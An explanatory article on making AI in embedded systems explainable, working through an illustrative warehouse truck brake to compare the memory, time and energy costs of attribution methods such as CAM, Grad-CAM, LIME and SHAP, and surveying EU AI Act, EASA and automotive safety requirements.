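# Explainability in embedded systems: when resource limits call for research and not only trade-off analysis

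## What is an embedded system, and what does it mean for one to be explainable?

An embedded system is a computer that sits inside a larger device and carries out a fixed function there. A washing machine or a pacemaker contains one, and a modern car contains dozens, which control parts such as the anti-lock brakes and the window lifts. Most people who use such a device never think of it as a computer, since it may have no screen or keyboard and does the same job for years. Its designers usually pick the smallest hardware that can do that job, because a bigger chip costs more and uses more power.

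That hardware is typically a microcontroller, a single low-power chip with a processor, working memory (SRAM) and permanent storage (Flash). SRAM holds the data the program is currently using and loses it when the power goes off, while Flash stores the program itself. Engineers measure both in kilobytes. A mid-sized microcontroller might have 512 kB of SRAM, while a laptop with 16 GB of working memory has more than thirty thousand times as much.

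Many embedded systems also have hard deadlines, time limits that count as failures if missed, because they control a physical process. A late video frame only annoys the viewer, but an airbag that fires late fails to protect the driver, even if the controller computed the right answer. A hard deadline applies every time, so engineers need to know the code's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware, rather than its average. For example, a routine that compares each object in a camera picture with a vehicle's path takes far longer with thirty objects in view than with two, and a test with few objects won't reveal the worst case. Engineers have to bound this time in advance and reserve that much in every cycle, even though the code rarely uses all of it.

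The bound matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause serious damage. Pacemakers and airbag controllers are safety-critical, while the display on a coffee machine is not.

### A truck with an automatic brake

An example of an embedded system is the braking system on an industrial truck that a person drives through a warehouse to carry pallets. A camera faces forward, and a small neural network on a microcontroller turns each picture into a score for "person in the path". When the score passes a threshold, the control program applies the brake. The network's behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure fitted to example pictures, not from a written rule for what a person looks like, so the braking can puzzle even the engineers who built the system.

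The truck's memory figures come from Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, who drew up a hardware profile for a generic chip with a Cortex-M7 processor. ("TinyML" is the field's name for machine learning on microcontrollers.) They start from 512 kB of SRAM and subtract 64 kB for the system software, 64 kB for the program's temporary data and 200 kB for the network:

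512 − 64 − 64 − 200 = 184 kB

For Flash they subtract only the stored network:

2,048 − 1,500 = 548 kB

The remainders are the headroom, which is what the main functions leave for explanations. Dehghani and colleagues used the profile to screen explanation methods for a skin-lesion classifier, as one step of a framework for choosing among such methods. The figures are planning values that nobody measured on a physical chip, but they are good enough to give a sense of scale. One colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size in their study, takes about 150 kB at one byte per colour value, so one spare copy of the camera picture would fill most of the truck's free SRAM.

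The two figures in the truck's time budget are made up for illustration. The program runs in cycles of 100 ms. In each cycle it spends 40 ms on control (reading the wheel sensors, computing speed and driving the brake) and 45 ms on perception (taking in a picture and running the network on it once from input to output, called a forward pass). If both figures are worst-case times, 15 ms remain for everything else, including explanations. At 3 metres per second, the truck rolls 30 centimetres in one cycle.

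### A definition with five blanks to fill in

If the truck's buyer writes into the contract that the brake "must be explainable", the supplier still doesn't know what to build. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), software engineering researchers took up this problem in 2019, when Köhl and colleagues noticed that people demanded explainability from systems without saying clearly what they meant by it.

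Bohlender and Köhl (2019) argue in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* that a system is explainable only with respect to some aspect of it and some group of people. Their example is a car navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next entrance because of a radio message about an accident on the skipped stretch. An engineer can find the reason in the log of incoming messages. An average driver cannot, but a small accident symbol on the map would immediately give them the same information.

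*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) offers a definition that much later work repeats, based on 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A, in a context C, if and only if an explainer E can give A information that enables A to understand X in C. Applying this definition to the truck requires specifying all five variables.

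The system is the brake and everything that determines its action: the camera, chip, network and control program. In *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*, Speith, Speith and colleagues (2023) also want the chip's own circuits to be explained.

The aspect is whatever somebody fails to understand. Chazette and colleagues found many candidates in the literature, including a system's reasoning, internal parameters, individual decisions and performance. The question "Why did the truck brake at 14:07?" is about a decision, while "How often does it miss a person in dim light?" is about performance, and even a perfect answer to the first does not answer the second.

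If the addressee is the driver, the context covers the driver's task and surroundings, including the time pressure and what is at stake. A driver who has just stopped on a ramp with another truck behind has a few seconds for an explanation. In a training session, the same driver has an hour and can follow an explanation that would have been useless on the ramp.

The definition is least restrictive about the explainer, which could be the microcontroller, a second computer or a person. Bohlender and Köhl count a printed manual as a good explanation of what a system can do, with the engineers who wrote it as its source. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, allow for a physician who interprets a diagnosis system's output for a patient, though they concentrate on systems that explain themselves directly to the end user. This freedom matters a great deal for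 a device with 184 kB to spare, because the chip that controls the brakes does not also have to produce the explanation.

The test of an explanation is whether the addressee understands, regardless of how much information it discloses. A printout of all the network's parameters would disclose everything to the driver without explaining anything. Chazette and colleagues regard this criterion as an advantage, because researchers already know how to measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. Bohlender and Köhl are more cautious, because people can feel that they have understood when they have not, and an engineer who receives a ready-made fix may correct a fault without understanding it.

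*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), the newest attempt to tidy up these definitions, compares four earlier versions and makes some changes that suit machines like the truck. An explanation has to contribute to understanding but need not complete it, and it serves a stated goal. The paper also separates the context of the event from the context of the explanation. In its example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and later learns from an app that the machine was cleaning itself. The explanation is no worse for reaching him at a different time and place and on a different device.

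Leue and colleagues go further and propose that only *provably correct* information should count. They think this is achievable because the systems they have in mind correspond to models "from the ground up". That may be true of a traffic controller that engineers derived from a formal model, but it is hard to see how a trained image network would qualify. Their two supporting traffic scenarios are also invented. For the truck, the 2021 version is the more useful standard, together with Bohlender and Köhl's simpler requirement that an explanation must not misrepresent what happened in the system.

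### Why engineers file it under quality

Requirements engineers sort the requirements for a system into two groups. Functional requirements specify what the system does, such as braking a truck when a person stands in its path. Non-functional requirements specify how well it does its job, or under what constraints. For example, it must brake the truck within 100 ms, keep working in dust, and let a mechanic replace its camera in half an hour. Explainability belongs in the second group because, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, such a requirement constrains how developers build a system rather than specifying a function.

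The line between qualities and functions is not sharp. Explainability reaches the truck only as functions, such as a dashboard symbol or an event log, and Chazette and colleagues describe translating quality goals into concrete functions as a normal part of the work. Classifying explainability as a quality still matters in practice, because qualities affect one another, while functions can be listed in a specification without interacting. A 2021 paper by the same researchers lists 57 qualities that explainability may help or harm. It may harm real-time capability, the ability to meet deadlines, because explanations may need extra computing power and extra processes such as data logging. It may both help and harm safety, since explanations can help a system meet safety standards but can also distract a user at a critical moment. The list is based on published claims and a workshop with seven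 requirements engineers. Designers can use it to see where to expect conflicts, but it contains no measurements from which to estimate how large a conflict would be on a given chip.

### Models people can read, and explanations computed separately

Some models, called interpretable models, need no separate explanation method because a person can read their structure as the explanation. One example is a small decision tree that brakes the truck if the nearest object is less than two metres away and the speed is over one metre per second. To find out why the truck stopped, an engineer follows the branches using the sensor values from that moment.

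The truck's image network offers nothing of the sort. Its score comes out of a very large number of multiplications, none of which means anything by itself. For such models researchers compute a post-hoc explanation, that is, they apply a separate method to a model that nobody can read directly. (The term has a rival use. Leue and colleagues call an explanation post-hoc when it comes after the event, whatever method produced it.)

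The most common post-hoc explanation for images is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Drawn over the camera picture, the scores form a heatmap that might highlight a pedestrian's legs or a reflection on the floor. Class Activation Mapping (CAM) and the related Grad-CAM compute the scores from values inside the network. LIME and RISE use only its inputs and outputs. They repeatedly alter or cover parts of the picture, run the network again, and record how the output changes.

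A heatmap can look convincing even when it is wrong. Its fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the network computed, and a common check is to blur the highest-scoring regions and see whether the network's output falls. If the heatmap highlights a pedestrian's legs but blurring them doesn't change the output, the legs were not the reason for it. An interpretable model doesn't have this problem, because its explanation is the computation itself.

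### Four people with questions about one stop

At 14:07 the truck brakes hard in an aisle that looks empty. The driver lurches forward and a pallet slides off. At least four people have an interest in how the brake works. The times below are rough figures chosen to fit the example.

| Addressee | What they want explained | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Why the truck stopped, and whether it is safe to go on | Within a second or two of the stop |
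| Maintenance engineer | Whether the camera, the brake or the software is at fault | Before the truck's next shift |
| Certifier | How the brake behaves across all the conditions it may meet | Before the first truck enters service |
| Accident investigator | What the system received and computed in the seconds before the stop | Days to months afterwards |

The engineering association IEEE makes a similar division in its transparency standard, 7001-2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple account of what the system is doing and why, certifiers need to scrutinise its processes, and investigators need to trace the internal steps that may have led to an accident. The standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimal to stringent. Leue and colleagues also include maintenance staff among the groups who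 might want explanations from that smart coffee machine.

The driver has the least time and needs the least detail. A symbol for "person detected, left" is probably enough, and a heatmap on the dashboard would be a hazard. The maintenance engineer can read a heatmap but will want to see it alongside the sensor values and brake pressure, because a smeared lens and a badly trained network can cause the same unnecessary stop.

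The certifier wants to know how the brake behaves in general, rather than what it did at 14:07. This includes how it behaves in bright and dim light, and with people standing, crouching or half hidden behind a rack. Explanations of single stops can't answer that question, however many there are and however good each one is.

The investigator can only reconstruct what the truck recorded, even with months to work and any computer to use. The truck has to make that record while it is braking, in the same 100 ms cycle as everything else. If its camera pictures are the size that Dehghani and colleagues use, the 548 kB of free Flash holds three of them uncompressed, which at one per cycle covers three tenths of a second before the stop.

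## What does an explanation cost on a small device?

After control and perception, the warehouse truck has 15 ms of processor time left in each 100 ms cycle, and 184 kB of working memory. Whether an explanation fits depends mainly on how many times the method runs the network and how much of each run it has to store. The standard attribution methods differ widely on both counts. The least demanding adds almost no computation to the forward pass the truck already runs, while the most demanding would take longer than the driver's shift.

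### Methods that run the network again and again

Like LIME and RISE, Kernel SHAP uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The three methods differ in how they alter the picture and how they use the scores.

To explain the stop at 14:07, LIME divides the camera picture into patches. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a different random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the network on every copy. Then it fits a simple formula to the results, a sum with one weight per patch. If the score for "person in the path" drops whenever a hanging strap is greyed out, the patch with the strap gets a large weight. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, because the formula only has to be accurate for pictures similar to this one.

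RISE works without the formula by laying random masks over the picture, running the network once per mask, and averaging the masks, with more weight on those that left the score high. Pixels that stayed visible in the high-scoring versions appear bright in the average.

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) compares the features of an input to players who must divide a prize, with the prediction as the prize. A feature's share is the average amount by which it raises the score when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. For a feature i in a set of features F:

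φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are visible.

Suppose the picture has only two patches, one with the strap and one with a reflection on the floor. The score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the strap visible, 0.3 with only the reflection visible and 0.8 with both visible. Revealing the strap adds 0.6 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its share is the average, 0.55. Revealing the reflection adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

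The exact calculation took four forward passes for two patches, and each further patch doubles the number. Dehghani and colleagues divided each picture into 196 patches when they tested the fidelity of their heatmaps, and the exact calculation for that many would need about 10⁵⁹ passes. Kernel SHAP therefore tries a random sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the scores, much as LIME does. It weights the combinations so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

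The user chooses the number of passes, and published figures vary widely. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) benchmarked several methods with the default settings of standard software, using 5,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, report over 1,000 passes for LIME and thousands more for SHAP. *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a survey of intrusion detection for connected devices, gives 10 to 100 passes as typical. An input with a few dozen network statistics needs fewer samples than a picture, but too few make the scores noisy, so two explanations of the same stop may disagree.

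On the truck, 1,000 passes of 45 ms take 45 seconds. This slightly overstates the time, because the 45 ms includes taking in the picture. But a pass can take much longer on other devices. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026), an ESP32-S3 microcontroller took 159 ms per frame for a network with only 20,595 parameters and a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. At that speed, 1,000 passes take more than two and a half minutes.

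Kernel SHAP can be far slower still. It hides a feature by filling in values from a set of background examples and averaging the results. The *Uncertainty Gating* benchmark used 100 background examples, so each combination of features requires 100 passes, and 1,000 combinations require 100,000. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that SHAP and LIME fit a new model for every prediction they explain, which takes a new round of calls to the AI system.

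### Methods that work backwards from the score

For each input value, the gradient of the score gives the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly. A program computes the gradient in a backward pass, which starts at the score and uses the chain rule to work back layer by layer to the input. One backward pass takes roughly as many multiplications as a forward pass and gives the rates for all pixels at once.

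Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of an image network, produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurred. Grad-CAM picks a stack near the output, where the patterns are closest to whole objects. *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning* (2021) sets out the steps. The program computes the gradient of the score y with respect to each map Aₘ and averages it over the map, which gives the map one weight αₘ. It adds up the maps using these weights and sets negative results to zero:

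heatmap = max(0, Σ αₘ Aₘ)

Finally, it enlarges the small heatmap to the size of the picture. The explanation requires the forward pass that the truck runs anyway, plus a backward pass through the last few layers.

CAM, the older method, needs no backward pass. It works on networks that average each feature map and feed the averages into one final layer, because that layer's stored weights already give each map's influence on the score. For 576 maps of 7 by 7 values, CAM needs 28,224 multiplications, compared with tens of millions for the network.

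A plain gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. If the network is already certain that it sees a person, a slight change to the person's legs barely moves the score, so the gradient is close to zero at the very pixels that matter. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a neutral picture x′, usually a black one, and fading in the real picture x in steps. It computes the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies by the difference between the two pictures:

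IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over the steps of ∂y/∂xᵢ

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. The *Uncertainty Gating* benchmark used 50 steps. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) notes that some refinements of the method improve the heatmap but need more steps. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) observed that gradient methods should in theory need one backward pass but often take as many as 15 for an accurate result.

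The table applies these counts to the truck, at 45 ms for a full pass in either direction. The last column assumes that the explanation runs only in the spare 15 ms of each cycle.

| Method | Extra passes | Processor time | Time until the explanation is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | None | Close to zero | Same cycle |
| Grad-CAM | Part of one backward pass | Under 45 ms | Under 0.3 s |
| Plain gradient | 1 backward | 45 ms | 0.3 s |
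| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 4.5 s | 30 s |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 forward | 45 s | 5 min |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 forward | 3 min 45 s | 25 min |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 combinations, 100 background examples | 100,000 forward | 75 min | 8 h 20 min |

The driver needs an answer within a second or two, so could use only the methods in the first three rows. A maintenance engineer who has until the next shift could wait 25 minutes for LIME if the truck kept the picture.

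### Why a backward pass needs so much memory

An ordinary forward pass uses memory economically. Liberis and Lane (2022) explain in *PEX* that most microcontroller software runs a network one layer at a time. For each layer, the software reserves space for the output, computes it, and then frees the input's space unless a later layer still needs that input. Peak memory use is therefore set by the layer whose input and output, together with anything kept for later layers, take the most space.

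A backward pass prevents this recycling. The network applies nonlinear functions between layers, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and how much a change in such a function's input affects its output depends on the input's value. The backward pass therefore needs these values, and it reaches the first layer last, so the program has to keep that layer's values until the end or compute them again.

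The network that Dehghani and colleagues used, MobileNetV3-Small, shows how quickly this adds up. Its first layer turns the 224 by 224 picture into 16 feature maps of 112 by 112 values. At one byte per value:

112 × 112 × 16 = 200,704 bytes ≈ 196 KiB

(A KiB is 1,024 bytes, which is also what Dehghani and colleagues mean by a kB.) This one result is already larger than the truck's 184 kB of headroom, and a backward pass to the input needs results from the later layers too. Near the output the maps are much smaller:

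7 × 7 × 576 = 28,224 bytes ≈ 28 KiB

Dehghani and colleagues estimate that CAM needs exactly that much extra memory. By the same arithmetic, Grad-CAM's short backward pass should also fit, yet their framework allows Grad-CAM only on a separate host computer. Memory is probably not the obstacle. Their catalogue also records whether a method needs gradients, which microcontroller software rarely provides.

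Training and gradient-based attribution both use backward passes, so measurements of training give a rough idea of how much more memory an attribution needs than inference on a real chip. On the ESP32-S3 board, which had an external memory chip to provide enough space, training peaked at about 750 KB, while inference took about 235 KB. This comparison overstates the memory an attribution needs, since training also stores a gradient for every parameter.

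The 184 kB figure looks optimistic. Under Liberis and Lane's rule, the first layer of MobileNetV3-Small needs memory for its input (147 KiB) and output (196 KiB) at the same time, 343 KiB in total, but the hardware profile reserves only 200 kB for the whole network. To stay within 200 kB, engineers would have to shrink the image or compute layers in pieces, as Liberis and Lane's compiler does.

Methods that use only forward passes also have memory problems. On the truck, a 45 ms explanation pass must be split into 15 ms parts over three cycles. The regular perception pass also runs in each cycle and would overwrite the half-finished results. The explanation pass therefore needs a second working area of 200 kB, but only 184 kB is available. A careful programmer could avoid this problem by pausing only at layers with small outputs. Kernel SHAP's background examples are harder to fit, because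 100 pictures of 150 kB each take up 15 MB and the truck has only 548 kB of free Flash.

Explanations can also run out of memory on larger machines. *ShaTS* (2025) applied SHAP to sensor data from an industrial plant, and with larger settings the calculation often needed more than the 16 GB of memory on the researchers' graphics card.

### When the processor has no time left

Engineers express the load on a processor as its utilisation. For each recurring task they divide the execution time C, taken at its worst case, by the period T at which the task repeats, and add up the results:

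U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …

For the truck, control and perception have a combined utilisation of 40/100 + 45/100 = 0.85. An explanation that takes 30 ms in every cycle raises this to 1.15. No scheduler can fit 115 ms of work into every 100 ms.

If the program worked through its tasks in order, it would fall 15 ms further behind in each cycle. After one second the brake would respond 150 ms late, and at 3 metres per second the truck would travel 45 centimetres in that time. A scheduler that gives control and perception priority keeps the brake on time, but unfinished explanations then accumulate.

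A utilisation below 1 doesn't guarantee that every task meets its deadline. A routine that runs for 200 ms without allowing interruptions blocks the brake for two full cycles. If it runs only once every five minutes, it adds less than 0.001 to the utilisation, which is too little to reveal the problem. An explanation routine on the truck therefore has to be interruptible, whatever its average load.

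The slow methods are at least easy to plan for, because engineers can calculate their worst-case execution time before building anything. LIME with 1,000 copies always makes 1,000 passes, so its worst-case time is about 1,000 times that of a single pass, plus the time for the fit.

### Energy

The energy an explanation uses is power multiplied by time. Liberis and Lane list a Cortex-M7 board with 512 KB of memory at 0.3 W, so a 45 ms pass uses about 0.0135 joules. Even 1,000 passes use only about 13.5 joules, which is negligible compared with the energy in the battery that moves the truck.

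This energy use matters for a sensor that has to run for years on a small battery. An AA cell holds very roughly 10,000 joules, enough for about 740 explanations of 1,000 passes each. At one explanation per minute, the cell would be empty in about twelve hours, even if the sensor did nothing else. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would use a tenth as much energy per explanation, if the chip had enough memory to run it.

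Engineers can get that memory by adding an external chip, but this uses more energy. *Feed-Forward On-Edge Fine-tuning Using Static Synthetic Gradient Modules* (2020), which concerns training on small devices, attributes a large share of an embedded device's power consumption to storing intermediate results externally and moving them there. Liberis and Lane report that earlier designs that moved part of a network's data off the chip also used more power. One with a microSD card was much slower as well, while one with a faster memory chip nearly kept its speed.

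### Displays, data links and 8-bit numbers

The device has to communicate an explanation to a person, even if producing it takes no computation. A heatmap needs a screen that can show images, and many embedded systems have only a few warning lamps or no display at all.

A heatmap of 7 by 7 values takes only 49 bytes, so it is easy to send to another device. The picture underneath is much larger, and without it nobody can tell what the bright spots refer to. Many vehicles connect their controllers by a CAN bus, a shared cable that in its classic form carries eight bytes of data per message. The heatmap takes seven messages and the picture takes 18,816. At a common speed of 500 kilobits per second, the picture would occupy the cable for more than four seconds, when the brake controller may also need to use it.

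A further obstacle is that developers usually quantise a network to save memory on small chips, converting its numbers from floating-point values to 8-bit integers. Rounding turns the network's smooth functions into step functions, whose gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, so a gradient method applied directly to the quantised network returns nothing useful. Developers usually compute the gradients on the original floating-point version instead, but that version differs slightly from the network that controls the machine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, a review, warns that quantisation can change both the predictions and the explanations.

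In *ExLightNet*, for example, Iftikhar, Rafiq and Hassan (2026) built a small network that detects attacks on connected devices, quantised it to 37 KB, and measured its speed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer. They computed the SHAP explanations on the floating-point version, and none on the Raspberry Pi. They point out that both versions share the same structure, and they list the stability of explanations under quantised weights as something still to verify. Their quantisation rounds only the stored weights and leaves the rest of the calculation in floating point. A version that runs entirely in integers on a microcontroller would differ more from the original.

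LIME and RISE can run on the quantised network itself because they use only its output. But an 8-bit output has 256 levels, and rounding can erase the effect of hiding one small patch.

On a microcontroller, the program that executes the network, called the runtime, typically contains code for the forward pass only. Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass, so engineers would have to write that step themselves or move part of the work to another processor.

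Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues measured how such a split affects speed in *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices*. They ran an emergency vehicle detector with Grad-CAM on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L, an accelerator chip that requires networks in 8-bit form, and on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, whose graphics processor can run both the detector and Grad-CAM. According to the paper, the Raspberry Pi with the Hailo chip typically detects vehicles faster than the Jetson. With Grad-CAM included, the Jetson was faster because the other board had to divide the processing, so a team choosing by detection speed alone would have picked the slower board for the combined task.

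### Measurements on real boards

The most complete measurements come from a cold store for apples in South Africa. In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) ran a temperature-prediction network on a Raspberry Pi 4, which computed a SHAP explanation only when the predicted temperature was outside the permitted range. They used a gradient-based version of SHAP with 100 background records. An explanation added about 195 ms, while the prediction took 228 ms. The system took about 555 ms from receiving a sensor message to producing a prediction, and almost half of that was spent passing messages between programs, which took longer than the explanation. With the explanation included, the total stayed below one second.

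That is plenty for a cold store with a reading every five minutes. It also shows that the *Intelligent defense at the edge* survey is too sweeping when it describes SHAP and LIME as prohibitively demanding even on gateways, the small computers that collect data from sensors. The survey covers intrusion detection, where a decision may have to come within a millisecond, and a computational load that is prohibitive there can be trivial in a cold store.

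The cold-store figures, which show the explanation taking less time than the prediction, don't carry over to the truck. Taguta and colleagues attribute most of the running time to the overhead of the Python software, not to the calculation. Compiled code on a microcontroller has little of that overhead, so the ratio between the two times could be quite different. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which timed explanations for intrusion detectors, warns that the ratio is only informative alongside the absolute times, because a moderate explanation time can produce a huge ratio when a prediction takes only tens of microseconds.

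Average processor use rose from 1.89% in cycles without an explanation to 2.42% in cycles with one. These figures need the same caution because they are averages over the minutes between readings. A burst of 195 ms barely changes such an average, but it would span nearly two of the truck's cycles.

Memory and energy use are less clear. The prediction program occupied about 727 MiB, more than 1,400 times the truck's entire SRAM, but Taguta and colleagues measured this before SHAP ran, so it excludes SHAP's own memory use. Their energy figure of about 0.7 watt-hours per prediction is what the whole installation, which draws 8 W, consumes in the five minutes between readings, and the explanation's share is too small to see in it.

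Singh and Roy report an average of 127 ms for explanations generated on the device, using a mix of Raspberry Pi 4, Jetson Nano and Intel NUC boards. That average seems too low given their statement that LIME and SHAP need more than 1,000 passes. Iftikhar and colleagues measured 2,197 decisions per second on a Raspberry Pi 4 with all four processor cores busy, for a network with only about 38,000 parameters. At that rate, 1,000 passes take 455 ms, and the image networks in a factory or a car would normally be much slower. The average probably includes many explanations from faster methods such as Grad-CAM, or comes mostly from the faster boards, but Singh and Roy don't break down the 127 ms by method or device.

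None of these boards is a microcontroller. The fault-diagnosis review found that only a small proportion of studies in its field include measurements on actual microcontrollers or industrial devices. It recommends testing memory, latency, energy and explanation stability on specific hardware before a method is called deployable.

In the meantime, designers of microcontroller systems have to work with proxies for actual resource use. Dehghani and colleagues timed CAM and its variants at 43 to 45 ms, but for a batch of 16 pictures on their own computer. They combined these times with estimated memory into a single score that gives 85% of the weight to time, and they did not measure energy. A proxy of this kind can rank methods that work in similar ways. In their comparison, for instance, reducing CAM's heatmap to a coarser grid cut the estimated memory from about 28 kB to 9 kB but added processing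 time. An engineer can't use such a proxy to determine whether a method will finish within 15 ms on a particular chip.

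## What do safety rules ask of explanations?

An engineer who can't fit Grad-CAM into the truck's spare 15 ms should check whether anyone requires it to run there. Manufacturers may not sell a product that breaks the law. Technical standards aren't binding by themselves, but customers write them into contracts and safety assessors measure products against them. Regulators also publish guidance on what they expect to accept. For embedded AI, the binding rules mostly concern records, instructions and human control, while the detailed expectations for explanations are in the guidance.

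### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI, and it places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam supervision. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The truck's brake could qualify, since it is a safety component and the law firm CMS lists machinery among the products concerned.

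Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and help the manufacturer monitor the product after sale. The article sets minimum contents for these records only for certain biometric systems, so the truck's manufacturer would have to decide which values to store. The article does not require a record of why the network produced a particular score.

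Article 13 protects the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which here is the warehouse operator. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and how to read the logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features that help to explain the output. A good manual would therefore meet much of this article.

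Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid. A truck manufacturer might meet these requirements with driver training, a warning symbol and a way to switch the function off.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has little effect on embedded products. A person has this right when a decision seriously affects them and the deployer based it on the output of an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure. If a camera unit in an exam hall flags a student for cheating and the school fails her, the school must explain to her the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the camera doesn't have to produce that explanation. The truck driver has no such right, because the truck's brake is not an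 Annex III system.

None of these articles requires an embedded product to explain each of its outputs. That could change in practice, because Article 13 requires "sufficiently transparent" operation but gives no measure for it, and the technical standards that should provide one are late. According to CMS, this delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the postponement came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change, though some provisions have their own dates.

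Article 2 exempts cars, aircraft and other products under the EU's vehicle, aviation, rail and marine equipment laws from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists aviation and automotive safety components alongside medical devices and machinery, with the August 2028 deadline. That is misleading, because Articles 12 to 14 will not apply directly to a car's brake controller.

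### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written unusually detailed guidance on explanations. The second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. It then sets out nineteen objectives that an applicant for approval should meet, which are condensed below.

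| Addressee | What the applicant should provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and certification authorities | Methods that explain the model as a whole, its single outputs, or both, and help to find bias and unintended behaviour | Mainly before approval |
| End users, such as pilots | Clear explanations of outputs that bear on their task, where the applicant has found a need, and warnings of unsafe operating conditions | Before, during or after the action, with more detail on request |
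| The operator and the manufacturer | Recorded data that reveal deviations from expected behaviour and longer trends | Throughout service |
| Accident investigators | The system's inputs and outputs in order of time, and signs of degraded communication with the user | After the event |

Explanations of individual outputs are therefore sometimes necessary, but the applicant determines which outputs need them. For a system that only improves what a pilot perceives, such as an enhanced traffic display, EASA adds nothing to the existing display rules. It expects explanations for decision support and higher levels of automation. A fully autonomous system with no end user has nobody to explain its outputs to during operation, though engineers and investigators still need their own explanations.

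In its guidance, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and no benefit from one. The pilot can receive it afterwards. EASA also counts training as "latent explainability", because a pilot who has learned how a system works can often infer why it acted. By this reasoning, the truck driver needs no explanation during the emergency stop, and the question becomes what the dashboard should show once the truck has stopped.

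The system must perform some duties during operation. It should report a confidence level for its output and check that its inputs lie within the range and distribution for which the applicant guaranteed its performance. Checking whether a picture is too dark takes almost no computation. Estimating confidence can take much more, since some methods run several networks and compare the results. Five passes on the truck would take 225 ms, about as long as several of the attribution methods. Recording is easier to move elsewhere, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to storage inside the AI system.

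EASA describes the 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet as definitive guidance. But according to its 2023 roadmap, EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition binds the project it is written for, so an objective can be compulsory for one manufacturer and advisory for the others. EASA also said it would at first refuse supervised learning in the two most critical classes of aircraft equipment, however explainable it is.

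EASA is developing firmer rules. It has proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would connect these specifications to the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA also took comments on a third edition of the concept paper until 12 August 2026.

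### Road vehicles

EU law requires new cars to carry an event data recorder, which stores values such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Investigators can use this data to learn what the car did, but not what image its neural network received.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, is the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for programmable safety systems. IEC 61508 would also cover the truck, either directly or through a machinery counterpart. Under ISO 26262, engineers identify the situations that could injure somebody, rate the danger of each, and apply stricter development methods where the danger is greater. For random hardware faults, they also calculate a probability of failure and show that it stays under a limit. The manufacturer's safety team and an independent assessor receive this evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. ISO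 26262 does not require an explanation of individual outputs for the driver or anyone else.

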